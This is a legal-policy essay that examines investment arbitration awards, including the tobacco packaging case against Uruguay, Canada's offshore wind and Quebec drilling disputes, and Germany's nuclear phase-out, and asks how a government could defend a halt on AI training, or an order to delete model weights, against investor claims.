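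Uruguay could rely on the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that requires its members to prevent misleading packaging and recommends large warnings. In early 2015, the tribunal admitted a joint written submission from the WHO and the convention's secretariat, and another from the Pan American Health Organization. It rejected later applications from a campaign group and an association of intellectual property lawyers. The health bodies wrote that the two measures were effective and supported by evidence. The tribunal drew on these submissions repeatedly and held that Uruguay, a country with limited resources, did not have to conduct its own studies. Switzerland had never joined the convention, so Uruguay might not have been able to use it to justify breaking a promise to Switzerland, but the tribunal used it as a reference point for deciding whether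 the measures were reasonable.

The claim about legitimate expectations failed because Uruguay had never promised Philip Morris that the rules would stay the same. The tribunal added that, given worldwide concern about smoking, a cigarette company could only have expected regulation to become stricter. Philip Morris also claimed a denial of justice because Uruguay's supreme court and its administrative court had interpreted the law on warnings in opposite ways, yet both had ruled against Abal. The majority found this surprising but not serious enough to breach the treaty.

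Uruguay won on every claim in July 2016, more than six years after Philip Morris filed the case. Philip Morris had spent 16.9 million dollars and Uruguay 10.3 million, together more than the damages Philip Morris was seeking. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay 7 million towards Uruguay's costs and to cover the fees of the tribunal and ICSID, about 1.5 million. Uruguay had to pay the remaining 3.3 million or so of its own costs.

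### Gary Born's dissent

Gary Born, the arbitrator appointed by Philip Morris, agreed with his colleagues about expropriation and the 80 percent warnings. He dissented on the single-presentation rule and on the contradictory judgments, which in his view had left Abal with no court to hear its constitutional challenge.

Born traced how officials had written that rule. It was missing from the draft of July 25, 2008, but appeared without explanation in a draft three days later, and the minister had the text by August 1. When Philip Morris asked for records of the ministry's deliberations, Uruguay produced six documents, none of which mentioned the rule. Born concluded that nobody had seriously studied it.

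Born also thought that the rule did not fit its purpose. It banned harmless variations, such as a seasonal design or a pack in another language, but allowed a local competitor to sell new brands that looked like versions of its old ones. Uruguay had already outlawed misleading packs, so he thought the new rule added only a ban on packs that were not misleading. He rejected the margin of appreciation because it comes from a European human rights treaty with different wording. He would still have given Uruguay substantial deference, but in his view officials deserved less of it when they had not used their expertise.

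The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, welcomed the result but drew a practical lesson from the dissent. Its *Philip Morris v Uruguay* (2016) recommends that governments make as strong a record as possible of their evidence and reasons. A government preparing a halt should do the same, because one different arbitrator could have given Born's view a majority.

### Two bans that survived and a permit that did not

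Uruguay only restricted the marketing of cigarettes. Two other governments banned a product outright and also won, both in claims under NAFTA.

In 1999 California decided to phase out MTBE, a petrol additive that had leaked into drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made methanol, an ingredient of MTBE, claimed about 970 million dollars from the United States. It alleged that California had meant to harm foreign methanol producers and favour American makers of ethanol, a rival additive (Hall 2013, *Case Summary*). The tribunal dismissed the claim in August 2005. It held that a non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government has given the investor a specific commitment not to adopt such a rule. Born contrasts the case with Uruguay's hurried ordinance, because California relied on a scientific study, public hearings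 and peer review. Mann, in *The Final Decision in Methanex v. United States*, took the award to mean that such rules will almost never count as expropriation. Mann had written a brief in the case for a sustainable-development institute and was pleased with the outcome. Not all later awards support so broad a reading.

Chemtura, an American manufacturer, sold the pesticide lindane in Canada until the country's pesticide regulator ended its registrations on health and environmental grounds. UNCTAD's *Chemtura v. Canada* puts the company's claim at 100 million dollars. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2010 for two reasons, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. Lindane was only a small part of the Canadian subsidiary's business, so losing the registrations did not substantially deprive Chemtura of its investment. The regulator had also acted without discrimination to protect health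 and the environment, which was a valid exercise of police powers.

In Bear Creek v. Peru (2017), the tribunal found that Peru had indirectly expropriated a silver project near Bolivia owned by Bear Creek, a Canadian company. Peru's constitution bars foreigners from owning mines within 50 kilometres of the border unless the government declares a public necessity, which it did for Bear Creek by decree in 2007. Indigenous Aymara communities feared for their land and water, and the government revoked the decree after large protests in 2011. The tribunal reasoned that Peru had withdrawn the project's legal basis and had negotiated with the protesters without giving the company a hearing. It also held that the exceptions in the trade agreement between Canada and Peru were a complete list, so Peru could not add a general police-powers defence. It awarded the company about 18 million dollars. One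 arbitrator, Philippe Sands, would have halved the award because the company had done too little to win the communities' consent.

California and Canada each regulated a substance for everyone who sold it, after experts had examined the risk. Under political pressure, Peru cancelled a permission it had granted to one named company four years earlier. Stopping all AI training above a threshold would resemble California's rule, while revoking a single developer's permit after a public outcry would resemble Peru's cancellation, even if the model really was dangerous.

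But these victories support police powers less than they appear to. Abal and Chemtura had kept most of their business, so both would have lost even without the police powers argument. The Methanex tribunal also held that it lacked jurisdiction, because California's measures did not relate closely enough to a company that only made an ingredient. Saluka is a better precedent than any of the three for cases in which the investor has lost everything, but it concerned a bank that was already failing.

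### Three kinds of training halt

If South Korea ordered an eighteen-month pause in large training runs but let companies go on selling their existing models, an American developer with a data centre near Seoul could switch many of its chips to serving customers. It would still have a functioning business, as Abal did, though it would have lost time, as S.D. Myers did. An expropriation claim would very probably fail. The developer's best argument would be that AI chips become outdated quickly, so eighteen months may be a large part of their useful life, but even that would be a partial loss. If the government kept renewing the pause without deciding what would follow, the developer might do better with a claim for unfair treatment.

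An indefinite ban on new training clearly lasts long enough to count as expropriation. A purpose-built training cluster in a remote place, with no customers of its own, might lose most of its value, especially if many idle clusters came onto the rental market at once. A developer that already sells its models might even gain from a worldwide halt, because its current models would stay competitive for longer.

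The owner of the remote cluster could therefore probably show substantial deprivation, and the case would depend on the police powers defence. The ban's permanence should not by itself defeat that defence, since California's and Canada's bans had no end date either. Germany's constitutional court did not regard even the forced closure of nuclear plants as expropriation, though it applies a narrower concept from domestic law.

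An order to delete model weights is the most severe of the three. Trade-secret law, like trademark law, lets an owner stop others from using what it protects. A ban on running a model leaves that right intact, but deletion destroys what the right protects. If the weights were the company's only product, its loss would be total and irreversible. States do order the destruction of dangerous property, such as infected livestock, and the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the models it had trained on users' pictures. But Everalbum had allegedly misled its users, while a deletion order under a halt might reach companies that had broken no law.

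Proportionality would therefore matter most here. A tribunal that followed Tecmed would ask why the government had not locked the weights away under supervision, so that they could be returned later. The government could answer that no storage is perfectly secure and that anyone who stole a copy could run the model at little cost. That answer is strong only if officials assessed the risk of theft before the arbitration. The developer would also lose much less if it could lawfully keep a copy in another country, though that would defeat much of the order's purpose. If the state kept the weights and used them itself, the company could allege a direct expropriation, and police powers would be a much weaker defence against that claim.

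### When the harm is a forecast

Both sides in the tobacco case accepted that smoking kills and disagreed only about whether a particular packaging rule would help. A government that stopped AI training to prevent a catastrophe would have to defend its belief in the danger as well as its choice of remedy. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018) questions whether tribunals would show the same deference where the science is less settled and no treaty like the tobacco convention exists. The tribunal's majority tied its deference to a strong scientific consensus and an acknowledged health problem. A developer's lawyers would quote those words, and they could easily find distinguished computer scientists to testify that the fears are exaggerated.

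Much of the reasoning does not depend on consensus, though. The tribunal judged the rules by what was known when Uruguay adopted them, did not require proof that they had worked, and accepted that a government may be the first to try a measure if it has a rational basis. Those points should hold for any risk a government has seriously examined. They would also protect a government if the feared capability never appeared, because a tribunal would not judge the halt with hindsight.

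In a 1998 dispute over Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeals body accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified scientists. Europe still lost, because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The ruling does not bind investment tribunals, and it applied a trade treaty with its own requirements for evidence. But it suggests that a government may still be able to defend a ban when experts disagree, if it can show which experts it relied on and why.

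An international halt agreement could supply part of that evidence. If a scientific body made the finding that triggered the halt and published its reasons, a small state could rely on that finding as Uruguay relied on evidence from the WHO. This could help even if the investor's home state had not joined the agreement, since the tribunal in Uruguay's case used the tobacco convention although Switzerland, the investor's home state, had not joined it. The finding would carry less weight if the body's members were deeply divided, or if governments had chosen them for their opinions.

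The companies' own words would also be evidence. The tribunal relied on internal industry documents, including Philip Morris's, which showed that manufacturers had marketed some cigarettes to reassure people worried about their health. AI developers have been far more open about the risks of their products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Having said this, these companies would find it harder to argue that no reasonable government could have believed them. An independent data-centre owner or a pension fund has made no such statement, and could more easily call the danger speculative.

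Claimants would attack the threshold itself, because any limit on computing power will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous smaller ones. Born criticised a similar mismatch in the single-presentation rule. On the 80 percent warnings, however, all three arbitrators sided with Uruguay. The figure could just as well have been 75 or 85, as the tribunal acknowledged, but the government had to draw the line somewhere. A computing threshold deserves the same treatment if officials can explain why they chose it, and their position would be stronger still if they had committed to revising it as the evidence changed.

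## Fair treatment during an open-ended moratorium

A government can defeat an expropriation claim and still lose the case. The Canadian province of Ontario suspended offshore wind development until scientists knew more about its effects. In 2016 a tribunal found no expropriation and accepted the suspension itself, but it ordered Canada to pay an American developer about 25 million Canadian dollars because Ontario had then left the company without a decision for years. A halt to AI training "until the risks are better understood" would expose a government to the same complaint, which the investor would base on the promise of fair and equitable treatment.

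### What counts as unfair

Investors often complain that a state broke a promise. The tribunal asks what officials said, how specifically they said it, and whether the investor relied on those statements when it invested. In the Metalclad case, Mexican federal officials had led the company to believe that it had every permit it needed for its landfill. A general law is a weaker basis for an expectation, because investors know that legislatures change laws.

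Tribunals have disagreed on claims over laws that a state passed to attract investment and later changed. Spain has lost more than twenty claims over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies but has defeated several others on similar facts. A tribunal unanimously rejected a claim for 353 million euros over Germany's new rules for wind power, brought under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026). An AI developer could easily find speeches in which ministers welcomed its data centre, but these would help it little compared with a signed agreement promising twenty years without new restrictions on computing.

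A state can also act unfairly without breaking any promise. A measure is arbitrary if it has no rational connection to the harm it is supposed to prevent. In Saluka, the Czech Republic lost on discrimination because it had rescued other large banks with similar bad debts but refused comparable help to the one with a foreign shareholder. Peru followed poor process when it cancelled Bear Creek's permission without first hearing the company.

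Whether a state's conduct is bad enough to breach the promise of fair treatment depends on the treaty. Some tribunals have read that promise very broadly where the treaty does not qualify it, as in many treaties from the 1990s. The Tecmed tribunal said an investor may expect the state to act consistently, without ambiguity and with total transparency. Hardly any government meets that standard for long. Later tribunals have often required less, but claimants still quote Tecmed.

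### The narrower promise in NAFTA and KORUS

Other treaties promise only the minimum standard in customary international law, the rules states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. NAFTA's three governments adopted this reading in a binding interpretation in July 2001. KORUS has the same limit, and since 2019 it has also provided that a state does not breach the standard merely by disappointing an investor's expectations.

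Governments often trace this standard to the Neer case of 1926, in which a claims commission refused to hold Mexico responsible for failing to catch the killers of an American mine superintendent. For a breach, the commission required something close to outrageous conduct. Tribunals now accept less, but it is hard to prove how much less. In principle, the claimant would have to survey how governments treat foreign investors and show that they act out of legal duty. Neither side produced such evidence in the Ontario case, so the 2016 award relies on earlier NAFTA decisions and legal scholarship.

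The most influential of those decisions, Waste Management v. Mexico (2004), describes the standard as prohibiting arbitrary, grossly unfair, unjust or idiosyncratic conduct, discrimination that exposes the investor to prejudice, and serious failures of due process, including a complete lack of candour by officials. Canada has accepted this description. In a later case about drilling in Quebec, Van den Berg, Haigh and Stern's *Final Award* (2022) required conduct to be "manifestly or demonstrably" arbitrary. The tribunal did not decide whether the standard protects legitimate expectations at all. The United States says it does not, and Canada says that at most a specific assurance could count.

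Investors do sometimes win under the narrower standard. In Bilcon v. Canada (2015), an American family won after provincial officials encouraged them to plan a quarry and a review panel then rejected it, largely on a ground they had no fair notice of. The tribunal in the Ontario case doubted that describing the standard with more adjectives would settle anything, so it turned to applying the standard to the facts.

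### Ontario stops offshore wind

In 2009 Ontario created a scheme under which a public body, the Ontario Power Authority, would buy renewable electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. Windstream Energy, a Delaware company managed by a New York private equity firm, signed a contract in August 2010 for a 300-megawatt wind farm in Lake Ontario, near Kingston. It was the only offshore developer with such a contract, and it put up a security deposit of 6 million Canadian dollars.

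The province had not yet decided how far from shore the turbines had to be. In June 2010 it had proposed an exclusion zone of five kilometres and asked for comments, and two thirds of those it received opposed offshore wind. In November, officials at the environment ministry still wrote that the remaining research would not delay any project. In December, officials from three ministries discussed ways to "move away" from offshore development, possibly while keeping Windstream's wind farm as a pilot.

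In January 2011 John Wilkinson, the environment minister, asked his deputy how the project would affect drinking water. The deputy could not say, and Wilkinson testified that he immediately decided he could not accept offshore wind. A manager in his ministry was unaware of any such decision, and on January 24 an official at the energy ministry wrote that the project would go ahead. As far as the tribunal could tell, nobody explained any of this to Windstream, which continued to invest.

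Windstream's representatives learned of the moratorium in a conference call on February 11, 2011, when they had expected to hear about the exclusion zone. Officials told them that the project would wait for scientific studies. When one representative replied that this sounded like termination, a manager from the power authority told him it was not. The same day, the government issued a press release headed "Ontario Rules Out Offshore Wind Projects". It left its regulations unchanged, so they still provided for offshore wind.

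More than a year of negotiation followed. The power authority gave up one of its rights to cancel the contract and accepted that the moratorium excused Windstream's delay, but it would not exchange the wind farm for a solar project. The government rejected a proposal to designate the wind farm as a research project, which would have addressed the scientific questions behind the moratorium while leaving it in place. The contract allowed either side to withdraw if such a delay lasted too long. By May 2012 it had lasted long enough for the power authority to withdraw, and the project could no longer attract finance.

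### Why the pause was lawful and the limbo was not

Windstream's claim eventually reached 568 million Canadian dollars, according to Energy Regulation Quarterly's *Windstream Energy NAFTA Arbitrators Order Canada to Pay 25 Million*. The company called the moratorium arbitrary and political. It also alleged discrimination, because Ontario had given the Canadian company TransCanada a new project after cancelling that company's gas plant, and had offered Samsung the solar contract that Windstream wanted. Canada replied that neither company had tried to develop offshore wind.

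The tribunal rejected Windstream's discrimination claims. It also found no expropriation, since the contract was still formally in force and Windstream still had its deposit, which was worth about as much as the company had spent.

The tribunal did not condemn the moratorium either. It accepted that Ontario could have been more open and that science was not the only motive. Offshore wind would have raised electricity bills, and many rural voters opposed it in an election year. But officials were genuinely concerned that they lacked the evidence to set an exclusion zone, and the tribunal could not find that the other motives predominated. Most governments that ordered an AI training halt would also have motives other than safety, so this part of the decision is useful to them.

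Ontario lost because of what it did after imposing the moratorium. It drew up research plans and dropped many of them, some for lack of money. A few studies appeared, on subjects such as fish and water quality, but they led to no change in the rules, and Canada's lawyers confirmed at the hearing that Ontario planned no more studies. Most importantly, in the tribunal's view, Ontario "did little to address the legal and contractual limbo in which Windstream found itself".

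The tribunal described two ways Ontario could have ended the uncertainty. It could have promptly completed the research, written rules for offshore wind and revived the contract, or it could have excluded offshore wind altogether and terminated the contract as the law allowed. Ontario did neither, and it left the negotiations to the power authority without instructions. The breach was Ontario's failure to provide clarity within a reasonable time.

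The tribunal did not say how long a reasonable time is. The project lost its financing only fifteen months after the moratorium, but that date mattered because of a deadline in Windstream's contract. A company without such a deadline might have to wait longer before it could complain. Ontario paid the award, which Global Affairs Canada puts at 25.2 million Canadian dollars in damages and 2.9 million toward Windstream's costs.

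### Windstream's second claim

Windstream took the first award as a sign that the project had a future, because the tribunal had said that the two sides could still reactivate the contract. It continued to develop the wind farm and looked for new investors. Ontario repealed the Green Energy Act in 2018, and in February 2020 the power authority's successor terminated the contract. Windstream started a second arbitration that December. NAFTA had ended on July 1, but its replacement gave owners of existing investments three more years to file.

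This time Windstream asked for up to 333 million Canadian dollars. It argued that Ontario had already damaged the investment and had now destroyed it by failing to finish the research or lift the moratorium, and by letting the contract end despite promising in 2011 to freeze it. Canada objected that the first tribunal had already decided the matter and that the new claim was an abuse of process, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2022).

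The second tribunal ruled on April 20, 2026, more than two years after the hearing. It accepted jurisdiction but held that the first tribunal's findings of fact bound both sides. It rejected every claim and left each side to pay its own costs, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026).

One reason was that the power authority's successor had always been entitled to end the contract unilaterally if it returned the deposit, and it had done so. (The tribunal's sentence on this point originally omitted the word "returned", which the tribunal inserted in a June 2026 correction to the award.) The company therefore could not treat the contract as a secure right to build. The first award had also compensated the company for the project's value beyond the deposit, so once it had the deposit back, there was presumably little left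 to pay for.

The tribunal also found no further breach of fair and equitable treatment, although Ontario had still not lifted the moratorium. A state that has already compensated an investor for leaving its project unresolved does not automatically owe more for each additional year. This offers some reassurance to a government planning a long training halt, but relying on it would be risky against a developer that owned its data centre outright. That developer would still hold a valuable asset after the first award, and no counterparty could end its ownership by returning a deposit.

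### Quebec cancels its permits

Four months after Ontario announced its moratorium, Quebec made the kind of clear decision that Ontario had avoided. A law passed on June 10, 2011 banned oil and gas exploration under part of the St Lawrence River and revoked the existing permits without compensation. CQDE (2022), an environmental law group that made a submission in the Lone Pine case, points out that the permit holders were all Canadian. They therefore had no investment treaty to invoke. Lone Pine, an American company, could invoke one because its Canadian subsidiary had acquired the rights to one of the permits by contract. It claimed US$103.6 million.

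The permit covered 13,541 hectares of the river, and Lone Pine planned to reach the shale gas far below by drilling sideways from the bank. Its best argument was that Quebec had not studied drilling under the river in this way. The assessments behind the law dealt with other areas, and a more relevant study was still under way when the legislature voted.

The tribunal agreed that the assessments did not specifically cover this part of the river, but it saw nothing illogical in applying their findings there. To win, Lone Pine would have had to show a "complete disconnect" between the law and the aim of protecting the river. The arbitrators declined to examine the studies in depth because doing so would have meant substituting their judgment for the legislature's. Lone Pine also accused the responsible minister of political motives. The tribunal said that even if this was true, the bill had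 gone through debate and public consultation and had passed unanimously.

Lone Pine had no promise to rely on either. Officials had talked to its former parent company in 2006 about a possible permit for the area under the river, but said nothing specific enough to create a legitimate expectation. The tribunal also dismissed the expropriation claim.

The arbitrators disagreed only about compensation. Quebec had refunded part of the permit holders' annual fees and let them credit their research spending to other permits. Nobody had yet done any work under the revoked permits. The majority found that the refusal to pay more was not grossly unfair. Lone Pine's appointee, Haigh (2022), in *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Arbitrator David R. Haigh K.C*, considered it inherently unjust.

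Quebec's permanent ban thus led to no damages, while Ontario's temporary pause was expensive. But banning AI training outright would not necessarily be safer for a government than pausing it. The 2016 tribunal did not object to the pause itself, and a permanent ban makes it easier for an investor to prove expropriation. Lone Pine had also lost only an unused permit, so a government that closed a working data centre without compensation could not count on a majority ruling in its favour again.

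### What a tribunal would ask about a training halt

A tribunal would want to see the evidence for the trigger finding. If it followed the Lone Pine decision, the government would only have to show some connection between the evidence and the danger. Tests on one company's model could then justify stopping similar training elsewhere, much as Quebec relied on studies of other areas. Under a treaty with a broader promise of fair treatment, the arbitrators might look more closely, though the tribunal in the tobacco case was divided on how closely to look. Since a government cannot know which treaty the first claimant will use, it should publish its reasons as far as security allows and preserve its internal records. In Windstream's first case, there was evidence that staff in the premier's office had deliberately deleted emails, but the tribunal did not need to consider what to infer from this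 because it had already found a breach.

Notice is harder to give for a safety measure than for most regulation, because a developer that learns in March that training must stop in June has a strong incentive to finish its largest run in May. An international halt agreement would partly solve this problem, because investors could read its published threshold and procedure long before the trigger finding. The order could then take effect immediately, with a prompt hearing for any company that denied that its training exceeded the threshold.

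The order should apply to everyone above that threshold, including the government's own laboratories and any favoured national company. Security exceptions need a separate justification. Any help the government offers afterwards should be just as even-handed. Windstream's comparison with TransCanada failed, but it would have been much stronger if TransCanada had also been an offshore wind developer. If a government buys out one idle data centre's power contract, the owner of the next will ask for the same terms.

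A government that halts AI training until the science improves must also assign the research to a named institution, fund it and have the results published. Ontario's unfunded research plans were probably worse than no plans, because they showed that officials knew what work was needed. The 2016 award doesn't require researchers to find an answer on schedule, and nobody can promise when they will know how to make a dangerous model safe. But after several years without an answer, the government would have to decide how to proceed.

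A law would help if it required a reasoned decision every year on whether the halt was still necessary, and set a later date by which the government must lift the halt, replace it with licensing or make it permanent. Renewing the halt each year in identical words would not be enough, because the investor would still not know what to plan for.

An international agreement complicates this, because a national government might be unable to lift the halt on its own but would still have to answer the claim. The government could freeze the deadlines in permits, grid agreements and power contracts so that developers did not lose these rights while the halt kept them from working. It could also let companies withdraw and recover their deposits. Ontario could have done most of this in 2011 without lifting its offshore wind moratorium.

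Windstream had a contract with a public body, so not every developer could make its argument. A company that had only bought land and chips would have fewer promises to cite. The closest parallel would be a developer whose state-backed power contract or subsidy required it to start operating by a certain date.

### The data-centre pauses in Dublin and Singapore

Ireland and Singapore paused new data centres mainly because they use so much electricity. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to assess each new application by its location, its ability to generate its own power and its willingness to reduce demand when supplies were short. The regulator had considered and rejected a formal moratorium, but in practice new connections around Dublin stopped. Companies that had already signed connection agreements kept them. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy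 that lets data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

Singapore was less open at first. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 without passing a law or setting an end date. In 2022 it invited applications for limited new capacity, and the next year it chose four proposals, from Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. Both governments took longer to decide than the fifteen months it took for Windstream's project to become impossible to finance.

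No treaty claim over either pause is publicly known. One reason in Ireland's case is that the country has no bilateral investment treaty in force, so American companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which run large data centres near Dublin, had none to use. Singapore has many treaties, including its free trade agreement with the United States, but its pause mainly affected companies that had not yet built anything and hoped to get one of the next approvals. Existing operators could even benefit, because the shortage of new space made theirs more valuable.

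The lack of claims is therefore weak evidence about whether a tribunal would have found the pauses fair. A training halt would affect companies that had already installed their chips, and those companies would have less reason to stay on good terms with the government if they saw no prospect of using the chips again.

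## How the German nuclear phase-out led to payment

Germany closed nuclear power plants that had operated for decades, whereas Dublin and Singapore mostly turned away data centres that had not yet been built. The closures came only months after Germany passed a law to keep the plants running longer. In 2021 it agreed to pay four energy companies about 2.4 billion euros. More than half went to Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state and had an investment treaty arbitration pending against Germany at the time. The tribunal never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty, and the other three companies were German and had no treaty claim. Many people still describe the payment as the price of the treaty because so much of it went to a company with a pending claim.

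### From production quotas to shutdown dates

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2002, without setting an end date. Under a law based on an agreement with the power companies, each plant received a quota of electricity it could produce from January 2000 and had to close once the quota was used up. An owner could transfer unused quota to another plant, normally from an older one to a newer one. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) puts the total for all plants at about 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh), roughly what one large reactor would produce in 260 years. Officials had based the quotas on an operating life of 32 years, which they considered long enough for the owners to recover their investment and make a reasonable profit.

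RWE, one of the German companies, had closed its Mülheim-Kärlich plant for good by 2001, but it still received a quota for the plant, which it could use at other plants. In return, RWE dropped its claim for damages over Mülheim-Kärlich against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its application for a licence.

The government elected in 2009 wanted to keep nuclear power for longer as a "bridging technology". On October 28, 2010, the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, voted to add more than 1,804 TWh to the quotas, enough to run each plant for another twelve years on average, and the law took effect in December. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. Five days later, the German environment ministry gave notice of a moratorium. That summer, parliament cancelled the extension and, for the first time, set a closing date for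 every plant, the last at the end of 2022.

The new law took effect on August 6, 2011, and immediately ended operation at eight reactors. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* lists Vattenfall's Krümmel and Brunsbüttel among them. Vattenfall owned half of Krümmel and two thirds of Brunsbüttel, and the German company E.ON owned the rest. Technical faults had kept both reactors idle for most of the time since 2007, which left more of their quotas unused. Brunsbüttel had 11 TWh left and Krümmel 88 TWh, about two thirds of the unused total at the eight reactors.

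### Vattenfall's arbitration

Vattenfall had already brought a treaty claim against Germany in April 2009 over environmental conditions for a coal-fired power plant at Moorburg in Hamburg. *Klage des Energiekonzerns Vattenfall gegen die Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2010), a Bundestag document, describes the claim, which press reports cited in the Bundestag put at 1.4 billion euros plus interest. The two sides settled after Hamburg eased the conditions.

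ICSID received the nuclear claim on May 14, 2012. Its *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) lists five claimants, the Swedish parent and four German companies, including the operators of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. The Energy Charter Treaty lets German companies claim against Germany if investors from another member state control them. Germany disputed the tribunal's jurisdiction, and in 2018 the arbitrators were still asking whether three of the German claimants qualified. The same question could arise if a foreign developer and a local company jointly owned a data centre.

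The claimants alleged expropriation, unfair and discriminatory treatment, and a failure to protect their investment. They also relied on an umbrella clause, under which a state breaches the treaty if it breaks a commitment to an investor. That clause could have helped Vattenfall, because the 2002 quotas came from an agreement with the government.

Vattenfall asked for 4,675,903,975.32 euros plus interest, according to a Bundestag document. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* rounds this to 4.7 billion. Some accounts give 4.3 billion, most likely because the claim shrank during the case. In 2017 the Constitutional Court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel that was part of the dispute, and the operators got the tax back. From 2019 Vattenfall reduced its claim several more times, mainly because the Krümmel company was selling unused quotas to E.ON. With interest, however, the claim eventually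 came to about 6 billion euros.

Germany tried repeatedly to end the case early. In January 2013 it argued that two claims about the fuel tax were manifestly without legal merit, and the tribunal rejected the objection that July. In 2014 it asked the tribunal to rule on jurisdiction before the merits, and the tribunal refused. The tribunal heard the case in Washington for two weeks in October 2016, and the public could watch most of the hearing online.

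A stronger objection arose in March 2018, when the European Court of Justice ruled in a case called Achmea. It held that EU law does not allow an arbitration clause in an investment treaty between two EU states, because such a clause takes questions of EU law away from the EU's courts. Sweden and Germany are both EU members, so Germany asked the tribunal to dismiss the whole case. The tribunal refused on August 31, 2018. It reasoned that the Energy Charter Treaty, which also has members outside the EU, contains no exception for claims by an investor from one EU state against another. (The European court itself extended its reasoning to that treaty in September 2021, six months after the settlement, and Germany has since left the treaty.)

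In April 2019 the tribunal proposed to decide jurisdiction and liability first and damages later. Vattenfall agreed, Germany strongly objected, and the tribunal dropped the idea in May. A ruling on whether Germany had broken the treaty might otherwise have come well before the settlement. Germany also tried to have all three arbitrators removed, in November 2018 and April 2020, and failed both times.

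The second hearing, held by video in November 2020, dealt with damages, although the arbitrators had expressly left open the merits, including whether Germany was liable. They observed at the end that the dispute was about whether owners should receive compensation when a democratic decision closes their plants early, not whether Germany should have nuclear power. They did not answer the compensation question. Both sides suspended the case in March 2021, and the tribunal closed it on November 9. Each side paid its own costs and half of the tribunal's.

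### Why the closures were lawful

E.ON, RWE, Vattenfall and the company that operated Krümmel had also complained to the Constitutional Court. Companies owned by the German state cannot normally invoke the constitution's protection of private property. The court made an exception for Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, because EU law gives companies from other member states, including state-owned ones, the right to establish businesses in Germany. Without the exception, Vattenfall would have had no effective remedy in Germany against the law.

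The court ruled on December 6, 2016, less than two months after the first arbitration hearing. It held that the closures were not expropriation. Under the German constitution, the state expropriates property only if it takes the property from its owner and acquires it for itself or someone else. Germany had acquired nothing, because the companies kept their sites and reactors, and the court did not regard an operating licence or a production quota as separate property that the state could have taken. It added that a restriction on use is not expropriation even if it makes the property almost worthless.

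Indirect expropriation under an investment treaty does not require any such gain. The court used a narrower concept because states often remove harmful property, such as the proceeds of crime, that they have no wish to own. If every such measure were expropriation, the legislature would owe compensation each time and would have far less room to regulate.

A law that only restricts the use of property must still be proportionate, so the court examined the phase-out in detail. It found the purpose legitimate because closing reactors sooner shortens the time people live with the risk of an accident. The companies objected that Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German plants. The court agreed that it probably had not, but found that parliament could still react. Whether a country accepts a technology with a tiny chance of an enormous accident is largely a political decision, and an accident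 abroad may change what the public will accept.

The court found the law a suitable measure because it reduced the risk from German plants, even though reactors just across the border would keep running. It also rejected the complaint that parliament had acted too hastily. Under the constitution, parliament has no separate duty to investigate the facts or give reasons, as long as the resulting law is constitutional.

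The court warned, however, that a wish to respond to changed public opinion will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments. In this case, weighty public interests supported the reversal, and the companies had operated for decades under a law that recognised nuclear power as a high-risk technology.

### What Germany still owed

Parliament could take back the twelve-year extension without paying compensation. The companies lost a great deal, because the extra quotas were almost twice what remained of the 2002 quotas. But they had done nothing to earn the extra quotas, which the government had granted for reasons of energy and climate policy, and they could not have reorganised their businesses around the extension in only a few months.

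The 2002 quotas were different because they were a form of compensation. Until 2002, the owners could run their plants without a time limit. In exchange for losing that right, they received the quotas and a government assurance of undisturbed operation. Parliament could not later cancel this transitional arrangement merely because it had reassessed the risks. When Parliament passed the 2002 law, it noted that it did not need to fix exact closing dates "at the present time". The court accepted that this might have allowed Parliament to set dates later, but Parliament would still have had to take the value of the quotas into account.

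The closing dates also treated competitors unequally. E.ON and EnBW, the fourth company, could use all their quotas at their remaining plants, with capacity to spare. Vattenfall would be left with about 46 TWh, nearly a third of its original quota, and RWE with between 36 and 42 TWh. Germany gave no good reason for closing Krümmel in the first group, after only 27 years of operation, when almost every other plant got its full 32. The government did not claim in court that Krümmel had a specific safety problem.

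Germany argued that Vattenfall and RWE could sell the quotas they could not use. The court replied that only E.ON and EnBW could buy them, so those two could largely dictate the price. It also pointed out that parliament could have avoided the problem with little loss of safety. The unusable quotas equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, and parliament could have accommodated them by setting different closing dates for individual plants, without delaying the overall phase-out.

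The second defect concerned money that the companies had spent because of the extension. RWE, for example, said it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 if the law had not encouraged it to invest in upgrades. The court held that the companies could rely on the extension from October 28, 2010, when the Bundestag passed it, until March 16, 2011, when the ministry gave notice of the moratorium. Anyone who invested earlier because of the governing parties' coalition agreement or the draft law did so at their own risk.

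The court gave parliament until June 30, 2018, to correct both defects. Parliament could let some plants run longer, make it possible to sell quotas on reasonable terms, or pay the companies. A payment had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of what the companies had lost.

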